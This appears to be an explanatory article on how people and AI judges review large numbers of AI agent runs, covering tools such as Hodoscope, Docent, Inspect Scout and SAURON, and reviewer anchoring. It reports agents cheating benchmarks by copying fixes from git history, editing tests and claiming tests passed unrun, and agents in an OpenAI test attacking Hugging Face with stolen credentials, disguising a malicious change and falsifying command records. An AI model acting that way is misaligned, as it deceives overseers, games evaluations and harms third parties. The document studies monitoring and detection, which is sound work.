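In a 2016 experiment by Ruginski and colleagues, people saw one of five displays: three versions of the cone, a single track with no uncertainty, or a set of possible tracks. According to lecture slides by Padilla, a co-author, participants rated how much damage the storm would do to a platform, from 1 (none) to 7 (severe). Their ratings depended on the display.

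Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr investigated the reasons in 2017. *Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2018) reproduces two of the hurricane displays, a cone and a set of tracks drawn from the same data. People who saw the cone tended to think its widening meant the storm was growing. People who saw the tracks understood the spread of possible paths better, but they could give too much weight to a single track if it passed through the location where they were judging damage. The tracks are only a sample of possible paths, so an oil rig directly under a line may be in no more danger than one slightly to the side. ENN's *Interpreting Hurricane Forecast Displays Can Be Difficult for General Public* reports significant misunderstandings of both kinds of display.

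A map is only loosely comparable to a set of answers, because a map has real distances and a set of answers doesn't, but readers could plausibly make both mistakes with answers too. They may take a feature of the summary, such as a large node, as a sign that an answer is correct, when it shows only that the answer is common. They may also open one answer and assume its details are typical of the set. Showing how many other answers share each detail could reduce the second mistake but encourage the first.

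### Comparing fragments

A merged graph is most useful when answers are short and similar in structure. Reif and colleagues show that it works well for several English translations of a French poem but is too tangled to read for stories about Seattle generated at a temperature of 1. Each additional answer adds another line, so adding answers doesn't make the graph easier to read.

*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares parts of answers by their function rather than their wording. The user supplies a criterion, such as whether an explanation is suitable for a young child. An AI judge picks out the relevant fragments, gives each a short label for its function, and rates it as positive or negative. In an explanation of immune cells, the judge labels a fragment about cells "shooting their special microscopic guns" as personification when the criterion is engagement, and as war imagery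 when the criterion is suitability for children.

The software, Evalet, places the functions from all the answers on a map, with similar ones close together. If another answer compares the cells to armored tanks, its fragment appears near the one about guns, although they share almost no words. Dots mark positive ratings and crosses mark negative ones, so a reviewer can see whether the judge rated similar fragments differently.

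Ten people with experience of language models used Evalet and a version that gave only an overall score and explanation for each answer. They reviewed 100 short horror stories with one version and 100 advertisements with the other, looking for faults in the texts and in the judge's ratings. They found an average of 3.4 faults in the ratings with Evalet's fragments and 2.3 without them. They found fewer faults in the texts themselves with fragments, 2.7 on average compared with 3.6, but this difference could be due to chance.

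Participants said that the fragments made them lose sight of the "bigger picture", such as a text's structure and coherence. They would therefore probably be less likely to notice two passages that contradict each other. But they felt more able to act on the faults they found by reading fragments (5.1 out of 7) than on those they found by reading whole texts (3.0), some of which were too general to suggest a fix.

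Evalet's labels leave out the topic where possible, so that fragments with different content can be grouped by function. The six Moon answers might therefore all get a label such as "states a precise distance" and appear in the same place. The wrong answer would stand out only if the judge detected the error and marked it with a cross.

On passages in which people had already marked errors, Evalet's method found 90% of the marked sentences, compared with 84% for a method that scored the whole passage first. Reviewers can check any fragment on the map, but fragments that the judge overlooked don't appear there, so reviewers would have to read the original answers to find them. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a second map for text that the judge didn't assess under any criterion.

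## How can unexpected behaviour be found among thousands of runs?

In SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software bugs, some copies of the code also contained the later version in which a programmer had fixed the bug. An agent could find the fix by running "git log", a command that lists saved versions of code, and then copy it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed one such command to an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked whether it was suspicious. The judge called it "a routine investigation step", but recognized the exploit immediately when they added a description of it.

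This was a single trial, but it shows why searching for a failure differs from discovering one. Reviewers can have software check every run for a failure they can describe. Until they can describe it, they need some other reason to open the right run.

### Searching for a known failure

Transluce released Docent in 2025 as a search tool. The user wrote a rubric describing a behaviour, a language model checked every run against it, and Docent grouped the matches. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. Users now explain their question to a coding agent, which writes an *analysis plan*, a short program with two kinds of step. Query steps select runs or earlier results using recorded facts such as scores. Reading steps send the selected material to a language model with a prompt.

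An example in the Transluce documentation looks for agents that tried to open files that don't exist:

| Step | What it does | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | Selects 100 transcripts | 0 |
| 2. Reading | Asks of each transcript whether this happened, and why | 100 |
| 3. Query | Collects the 100 answers in one list | 0 |
| 4. Reading | Groups the answers by root cause | 1 |

The model in step 4 receives only the answers from step 2, so a detail missing from those answers can't affect the groups. A reading step can attach citations that open the relevant passage, but Transluce's *Docent Agent* notes that the step can cite only what it received. A reviewer who doubts a group therefore has to go from the group to an answer, and from there to the transcript.

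A person can also be asked to approve the plan before any model reads anything. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that coding agents may misread data or pick convenient examples, and that the final report won't reveal this. In its demonstration, Transluce took about 15 minutes to find cheating on SWE-rebench, another software benchmark. The plan selected 200 runs that had all solved their task. A reviewer can see from the query that the plan skips failed runs, so it would miss cheating that didn't work.

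Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs, turns a question into a *scanner*. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* defines a scanner as a function that takes part of a transcript and returns a readable result. Some scanners look for a text pattern, such as "command not found" in a tool's output. Others ask a language model a question, such as whether a badly configured environment kept the agent from finishing. The model's result includes an explanation with links to particular messages. Scout saves the results as a table, which an analyst can sort by model or task.

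People often have to revise a scanner after reading its results. Dubois and colleagues' keyword search missed many refusals on Cybench, so they replaced it with a model that sorted runs into four categories: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical. The model chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 labelled runs. The team still noticed agents that had given up after declaring a challenge unsolvable, and widened the definition of indirect refusal to include them. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, so scanners for subtler faults may be less accurate.

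A scanner can also do better with information that isn't in the transcript. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that its AI reviewers detected shortcuts more reliably when given the intended solution to each task. The reviewer can then compare the run with that solution, even if nobody has described the shortcut.

### Asking broader questions

Reviewers can make their searches less specific. Transluce suggests starting with a rubric such as "cases of cheating" and refining it after seeing some results. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category, so that a scanner can report cases that fit no named category. Docent's early users could come across very odd behaviour this way. In one example from Transluce, GPT-4o repeatedly failed a task and then began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts".

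*TraceDance* (2026) describes a larger search of this kind. One model extracted possibly undesirable behaviour from 20,000 real agent sessions, and a stronger model grouped equivalent findings into families. People then selected the families that recurred and that software could locate in the session records. The final collection had 28 families, including one in which agents claimed that tests had passed when they had not run any.

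These methods still depend on a model to decide what looks wrong, and the judge in the git log trial would have reported nothing. *TraceDance* also drops behaviour that doesn't recur, which makes sense for building a benchmark but could remove a rare and serious failure.

Comparing groups of runs can give reviewers a reason to investigate even when they don't know what fault to look for. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a case at the AI company Poolside. A model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend of training, but its scores on other benchmarks didn't. This made the team suspect cheating, and they found that the agent's environment contained the git history. A chart of scores was enough to raise suspicion here, but it wouldn't have helped with a fault that left the score unchanged.

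### How Hodoscope works

Hodoscope, the software that Zhong and colleagues built, compares what agents do instead of how they score. It needs at least two groups of runs, such as several models on one benchmark, or one model on two kinds of task. No part of the software decides whether an action is wrong. It has five steps:

1. A language model summarizes each action (usually one tool call) in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a Django file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". Leaving out the names of files and projects lets similar actions from different tasks end up together.
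2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. A method named t-SNE places each action as a point on a flat map, trying to keep near neighbours near each other. To stop large groups from dominating the layout, the software temporarily adds copies of points from smaller ones.
4. For each group, the software estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
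5. It ranks the group's actions for reading, favoring those in distinctive areas that are far from actions already chosen.

If there are K groups and f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, the difference in step 4 is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [sum of f_h(p) over every other group h] / (K − 1).

The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue. Here are three possible places on a map of three groups:

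| Who does it | Density of A | Density of B | Density of C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.145 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

In the top row, the other groups average (0.05 + 0.01)/2 = 0.03, and subtracting this from Group A's rate leaves 0.27. Group A's rate is the same in all three rows, but the red fades as the other groups' rates rise, and disappears in the bottom row. If every model copied code from the git history at the same rate, the colors would not reveal it.

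For the ranking, the software first converts the difference into a weight w. Positive differences get weights from 0.1 to 1, and negative ones get weights from 0 to 0.1. The first action chosen is the one with the highest weight. After that, each remaining action i, at position x_i on the map, gets

score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) × (distance from x_i to the nearest action already chosen),

and the highest score goes next. An action with a weight of 1 that is 0.1 units from a chosen action scores 0.1. One with a weight of 0.6 that is 2 units away scores 1.2, so it comes first even though it is less distinctive. This prevents the top of the list from filling up with near-copies of one command. A fault common to all groups has a weight of 0.1 and may still appear in the list, but usually only if it is far from everything the reviewer has already read.

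### Tests on 63,000 actions

Zhong and colleagues tried the software on three collections totalling more than 63,000 actions. In the first, they compared 15 models on Commit0, which removes most of the code from a real project and has agents rewrite it. In the second, they compared GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, with GPT-5 on the original tasks. In the third, they compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models, because its first SWE-bench evaluation had left later fixes visible in the git history.

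In the iQuest runs, only 79 of 4,006 actions used git log, but they formed a cluster that reviewers could pick out within minutes. On ImpossibleBench, the authors opened 12 actions and found several ways of cheating, such as changing the tests and adding special cases to the code. The other two investigations required opening fewer actions, and each of the three took under ten minutes.

Commit0 produced a new finding. The map for a model named MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of git commands, and the actions in it showed the agent finding the removed code in the project's history and copying it. OpenHands, whose published agent runs supplied the data, confirmed the flaw. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the scores of five models fell:

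| Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

The evidence is strongest for MiniMax-M2.5, which also took 1,404 seconds after the repair, up from 376. The other falls are harder to interpret. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks, so a fall of about 12.5 points would mean failing only two more tasks. Agents' results can vary that much between attempts, though it would be a coincidence for all the scores to fall.

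To measure the reading involved, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules that identify clear cases of cheating, and recorded how far down the list the first one came. They repeated this ten times for each collection, using a random half of the actions and a new map each time. The table shows average positions:

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the group examined | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
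| Share that the rule counts as cheating | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| First case, Hodoscope's order | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| First case, random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

In each collection, the text read before the first case was less than 5% as long as an average transcript. If K of N actions are cheating, the first one in a random order comes at position (N + 1)/(K + 1) on average, which is 5.7, 89 and 30 for these collections. The figures for random order are close to these values.

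### Which parts of the method matter

Zhong and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the software and measured the same position again:

| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker, cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
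| Standard clustering (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |

The version that doesn't compare groups starts with the most crowded parts of a group's own map. It did almost as well as the full method on Commit0 and iQuest. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, but the results without it varied widely there (standard deviation 72).

Spreading the choices across the map without considering density was worse than random order in all three collections. Summaries mattered most for iQuest, probably because the raw commands contain many project names that separate similar actions. The weaker models, from 2024, did about as well as the newer ones, which makes the method cheaper.

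HDBSCAN, the clustering method in the last row, learned clusters from the other groups and ranked the remaining group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. It finds isolated oddities as readily as repeated behaviour, and most isolated oddities are harmless. Its settings were also chosen using the right answers, which a real user wouldn't have.

### How new were the discoveries?

All three collections contained known kinds of cheating. Programmers had reported the git-history problem on SWE-bench in 2025, and CAISI lists it among the ways an environment can leak solutions. Commit0's leak was new, but anyone who knew of the SWE-bench one could have searched the runs for "git log". It was also the easiest of the three to find. One in six of MiniMax-M2.5's actions involved it, so someone reading actions at random would have had to read only six on average to find an example.

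The reviewers were the authors themselves. Two of them, Zhong and Raghunathan, had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. Zhong and colleagues describe the rediscoveries as blind, but someone who has studied this sort of cheating will recognize a suspicious git command faster than a newcomer. The judge in the opening example read the same kind of command and did not flag it. The ranking test uses no human reader; a rule counts the case as found as soon as it appears in the list.

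If a reviewer overlooks the first case, the next may be some way down the ranking. The top 20 actions contained an average of 5.6 cases on Commit0, but 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on iQuest. The low numbers are partly deliberate, because the ranking is designed to avoid repetition, and a reviewer using the map can look for more cases by clicking on neighbouring points. The rules for what counts as a case are also strict, so some of the remaining actions may have been other kinds of cheating.

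A measure that stops at the first case doesn't show how many kinds of unknown failure there are or how many of them the list includes, which is what a reviewer would most like to know. A list that has one kind at position 1 and misses five others would get a perfect score. Zhong and colleagues chose this measure because they see the software as a source of candidates for people to check, but it can't show whether a reviewer who has found one problem should keep looking.

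The positions also count only actions in the group known to contain the problem. Someone who opened Commit0 without knowing which group that was would have 15 lists, one for each model. If they read the top action in each list, they would read up to 15 actions to find the first case, compared with one in the published result. That is still very little reading, but many of those actions would reflect harmless differences, such as a preference for one debugging method over another.

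### What a flat map distorts

The map squeezes 3,072 dimensions into two, and some of what it shows isn't in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that the strength of a cluster can't be read from a t-SNE map. The reason lies in how t-SNE measures closeness. It scores how near point j is to point i as

exp(−d_ij²/2σ²) / [sum of exp(−d_ik²/2σ²) over every other point k],

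where d is the distance between two points and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels. The map is therefore the same.

t-SNE can draw two clusters as separate islands even when they differ very little. Suppose points are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 3 units apart across clusters. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, which makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.44. Points in different clusters are then only 4% farther apart than points in the same cluster, rather than three times as far apart, but t-SNE can draw the same two islands for both datasets. An island could therefore come from a very small difference in wording, though the text of the actions confirmed that the island of git commands was real.

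The opposite error is more serious for rare failures. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. A single bizarre action could therefore appear among routine file edits. Hodoscope calculates densities from the map, so it would then rank the action as routine too. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. In each of their tests, the cheating appeared in at least 132 actions by their counting rules.

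In other experiments by Bergam and colleagues, adding a single point destroyed a clear picture of two clusters. Hodoscope's results were steadier than this might suggest, since the position of the first case barely changed across ten new maps. Readers can also misread the maps. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), analysts commonly interpret the gaps between clusters as real distances, even with methods that don't preserve them. A cluster far from the rest isn't necessarily stranger than one nearby.

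### Using discovery in practice

A team that monitors agents in everyday use would first have to decide which groups to compare. Comparing a new version of a model with the old one reveals new behaviours but hides those they share. Also ranking each version by its own density, without the subtraction, makes shared faults more likely to appear. Changing the conditions of some runs can help too. For example, if some runs used a copy of the environment without the git history, copying from the history would differ between groups even if every model did it, though someone would have to think of removing the history.

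The team would also need to read some whole runs, because a map of actions leaves out faults that depend on details or on several steps. Hodoscope's instructions exclude names and the content of successful output from the summaries, so an agent that deletes a customer database could get nearly the same summary as one that deletes a scratch copy. In the train-ticket example, "Loaded 400 of 412 rows" is successful output, so the summary probably wouldn't mention the missing rows. It would be just as hard to see that the agent mistakenly removed duplicates after adding up the amounts, because each action looks normal alone. If the team chooses the whole runs at random, it can also use them to calculate an upper bound on undiscovered failures, which it can't do with a ranked list.

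Summarizing and embedding everything is fairly cheap. For the 11,855 actions in the iQuest comparison, it cost about $35, or 0.3 cents each. Checking the candidates takes more of a person's time, but Transluce's *Best practices* warns against having a model do this by comparing two runs, because it is likely to report a difference whether or not one exists. Asking the model to measure each run separately and then comparing the measurements is safer.

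Once a reviewer has confirmed a new kind of failure, they can describe it and search every run for it. Zhong and colleagues tried this by adding six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to an AI judge's prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-4.1 then caught 44% of the cheating runs, up from 36%. GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%, possibly because it focused on the six patterns over others. A team that adds a new kind of failure to its search should therefore retest how well the search finds previously known kinds.

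## Can AI readers do the reading?

When there are too many runs for people to read, evaluators often have language models read them and write a report. The reviewer then reads the models' text instead of the runs. This text usually has several layers, each written from the one below, and a mistake in a lower layer is hard to see from a higher one.

### How an error travels upward

In the train-ticket example, the agent loaded only 400 of a file's 412 rows. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 similar runs and has models process them in four steps:

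| Layer | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The whole run | "Loaded the bookings, filtered them and reported a total" |
| Flag | The summary | "No problem found" |
| Cluster label | All summaries without a flag | "Routine expense calculations" |
| Report | The labels and the size of each cluster | "Most agents completed the calculation without problems" |

Only the model that wrote the summary had access to the missing rows. Every later layer accurately reflects its input, so a reviewer who compares the report with the labels, or the labels with the summaries, will find that they agree.

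Small losses add up across layers. If each of the four layers passes on 90% of the failures that reach it, only about 66% of failures end up in the report. A layer can also add false claims, but these are easier to catch than omissions because a reviewer has a claim to trace back to the run.

A summary that relies on how a run ended is especially risky. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the mistakes. In 84.1% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

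### A thousand pages of AI analysis

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their method and its limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

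They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a cost of about $400,000 in usage credits that OpenAI provided. The main process had three layers:

1. The model went through every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour. It explained each relevant entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the transcripts, and wrote down its conclusions.
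3. The investigators read these documents and checked some of the passages themselves.

The investigators ran twelve of these searches on the full collection. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the searches, the investigators didn't have time to read much of the final analysis. They tried to spot-check the rest, but had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

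Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

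GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in six days without AI help. At 250 words a minute, three people reading ten hours a day for six days would get through about 3.6 million tokens, which might be the length of a single transcript. Without AI readers, unreliable as they were, almost everything would realistically have gone unread.

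### Tracing 100 random messages

One check started from the agents' messages instead of the AI reports. To find out whether OpenAI's transcripts covered all the agents involved, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that had written each one.

When they first tried this, they had about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the search found the writers of only three of those, which suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, reached a similar conclusion, and supplied a much fuller set.

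Given about 1,300 transcripts, an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 newly sampled messages and the probable writer of six more. One failure in 100 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.7% on the share of messages whose writers were missing. This is consistent with the investigators' estimate that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. They estimated that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because many had gaps.

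An AI agent did this tracing too, and it could make mistakes. In the earlier round, a more detailed search by OpenAI found six of the 15 writers instead of three. But a person can check a claimed match by opening the action, which is much easier than checking a summary of a whole transcript. The test shows only that the transcripts were there, so the analysis agents could still have misread them.

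### What AI judges overlook

The "git log" trial by Zhong and colleagues showed that a judge can miss behaviour it is able to recognize. In the OpenAI investigation, an early search for deception similarly missed cases in which agents had falsified the record of their own commands. The investigators found examples during follow-up work and wrote a new search for tampering. It led them to at least 96 affected transcripts but still missed several cases.

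Telling an AI judge to look for cheating in general may not be enough, though Zhong and colleagues don't claim that AI judges will always be this unreliable. In their test on ImpossibleBench, the standard prompt included both this instruction and a rule against changing the tests. GPT-4o-mini still caught none of the cheating runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, though GPT-5.4-mini caught most of them with the same prompt.

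### Finding the step that went wrong

A flag on a 50,000-token run is more useful if it points to the faulty step. *TRAIL* (2025) tests whether AI readers can locate faulty steps, using 148 agent traces in which people marked 841 errors and sorted them into 21 types. Of these traces, 117 come from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and 31 from SWE-bench.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, report recent scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model either read the whole trace in one pass or used SAURON, software that has the model search the trace in small pieces and check what it finds. The table shows the share of marked errors that each found:

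| Method | GAIA, right place | GAIA, right place and type | SWE-bench, right place | SWE-bench, right place and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, one pass | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| Sol, SAURON | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |
| Terra, one pass | 48% | 16% | 17% | 5% |
| Terra, SAURON | 77% | 40% | 57% | 7% |

Searching in pieces helped both models, and Terra with SAURON found more of the locations than Sol did. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the SWE-bench traces are much longer. That may be why the scores are lower there. These percentages measure only the share of errors found, so a judge's score doesn't drop when it also flags sound steps as errors.

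Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the *first* mistake in each failed run. The best model named the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps in 48.7% of the software runs, which may be close enough for a reviewer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found similar scores for locating the critical step. Its method was right 34% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the same model with a direct prompt.

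Newer models have replaced all six of these judges. It also seems possible to train a model to locate the first mistake in a run. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model on human-labeled runs, and it did this better than the large models did.

### Telling failed runs from sound ones

The same six models also judged whether each run contained a mistake at all. There were 306 failed software runs and 294 correct ones, and the published scores imply these rates for two of the judges:

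| Judge | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 0.48 |

GPT-5.5 has a much lower threshold for flagging a run than Claude Opus 4.6, but neither model separates failed runs from correct ones well. A reviewer using GPT-5.5 would still have to read more than half of the correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 would leave about two-thirds of the failures unflagged.

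Rahman and colleagues score judges by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are right. The best F1 on computer-use runs was 88%, but flagging every run would score 86%, because three-quarters of them had failed. On the software runs, the best judge scored 70%, and flagging every run would score 68%.

### Linking claims to their source

In one of SAURON's examples, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report. The agent replies that it has done both. The software finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved.

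The AI reader submits each figure as a claim with the location of its source. A separate checker opens that location and compares exact values mechanically. It sends claims that need interpretation to a model that is given only the claim and the cited passage. A verdict must rest on claims that pass this check, and it comes with a list of them.

Sanayei and colleagues tested the software on 637 pairs of runs, with a fault planted in one run of each pair. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the software detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two other AI judges that received the full trace detected 74% and 84%, with false-alarm rates of 7% and 13%.

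Checking the claims accounts for only part of this performance. In a separate test, removing the check lowered SAURON's F1 from 0.96 to 0.93 and cut its cost by 40%. Access to the right evidence mattered more, since withholding the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. The judges also had a list of requirements to test, so the results don't show how well the software would find a fault nobody had anticipated.

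Links also have limits for human readers. Wijk and colleagues found short passages hard to interpret without a lot of context, so a link should open the passage where it occurs in the run. The passage may also be false. About 7% of their transcripts contained falsified command records, though all those they found were small tests.

### Auditing what the AI didn't flag

As with any screen, the only way to find what the AI missed is to check material it didn't flag. In the OpenAI investigation, the analysis agents sampled at random from a search's findings, but the investigators also read some random sections of transcripts themselves.

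The tampering search left about 1,200 transcripts without a confirmed case. If people had read a random 100 of them and found no tampering, the search could still have missed up to about 36 cases, by the rule of three. Reading those 100 would have taken 5,000 hours, even if each were only a million tokens long.

The tracing check was feasible because it sampled single messages. An audit of long runs could also sample short sections, but the reviewer would miss faults that can be found only by comparing two distant sections.

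### Adding a second model

A second AI reader helps only when it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how short texts relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine models were worth about two independent votes, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

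The survey correction for repeated runs explains how nine judges can be worth only two independent ones. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8ρ) independent ones, which equals two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/ρ, or about 2.3, independent ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of questions.

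For review, it may therefore be better to send a person every run on which the models disagree than to decide by vote. The person will then have to read some false alarms. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that this method also misses errors all the models share, because they produce no disagreement.

Choosing a model from a different developer should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more when two models share a developer or base architecture. Errors also overlap more when both models are accurate, so two of the best models may not be the most useful pair. Using a different family also helps when the first reader comes from the family under investigation, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. None of these three tests of overlapping errors used agent runs, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

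### Asking for contrary evidence

A prompt can also ask the AI reader to look for evidence against its own conclusion. For the malicious code change, the prompt might ask what a security officer at Hugging Face would object to. This could counter the tendency to adopt an agent's viewpoint, but there is little evidence that it does. Wijk and colleagues got "somewhat better results" by adjusting their prompts, but that doesn't test any particular wording.

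One of their twelve searches did look for behaviour in the agents' favour, in this case attempts to warn a human. It found three to six agents that had briefly considered giving a warning and none that had given one. The instructions asked for relevant entries "if any", so the model could report that there were none. A prompt that demands an objection to every conclusion is riskier because the model may invent one, just as an analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

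## What anchors a reviewer, and what reduces it?

When an AI judge has already read a run, the reviewer often sees the judge's score first. The score may be useful, but it also gives the reviewer a starting point. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people often estimate by adjusting an initial value and usually adjust too little, a tendency they named *anchoring*.

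In one demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. The 20-point difference between the estimates was 36% of the 55-point difference between the starting numbers. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

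An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there. A reviewer who forms an opinion from the first pages of a run may also revise it too little, even with no AI score on the screen.

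### Anchors on a review screen

Several ordinary features of a review tool can act as starting points:

| On the screen | How it might influence the reviewer |
|---|---|
| First output shown | Sets the standard for judging the others |
| Default ranking | Makes the top run seem the worst, or the best |
| AI score | Draws the reviewer's own rating toward it |
| Highlighted passage | Suggests that the fault is here and the rest is sound |
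| Fluent rationale | Makes the verdict seem well checked |

Researchers have tested scores, flags and suggested labels much more than the other features. The effect of fluent writing is still a guess. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that confident language makes people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, but found no study that had tested this directly.

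### How a shift changes a decision

Suppose a reviewer working alone would rate a run 3 out of 10 for risk, but first sees an AI score of 9. If the reviewer moves 40% of the way toward that score, the reported rating is

3 + 0.4 × (9 − 3) = 5.4.

If the team holds back every run rated 5 or higher, the AI score has changed the decision from release to hold. In general, a reviewer who would have given a rating of r and sees an AI score of a reports 0.6r + 0.4a. Setting this equal to 5 gives the lowest unaided rating at which the reviewer would hold the run:

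| AI score | Unaided rating needed to hold the run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 2.3 |

Low AI scores are the greater danger in oversight. After seeing an AI score of 1, a reviewer who would have rated a run 7 rates it 4.6 and releases it.

A reviewer can be right to move toward an AI score, because the score usually contains some information about the run, whereas the wheel's number had nothing to do with Africa. If the reviewer and the AI judge make independent errors of about the same size, the average of their ratings will tend to be more accurate than either one, so the reviewer should move halfway. To find out whether people rely on AI too much, experimenters therefore have to include cases where the AI is wrong.

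### Wrong AI ratings in medicine

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
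|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

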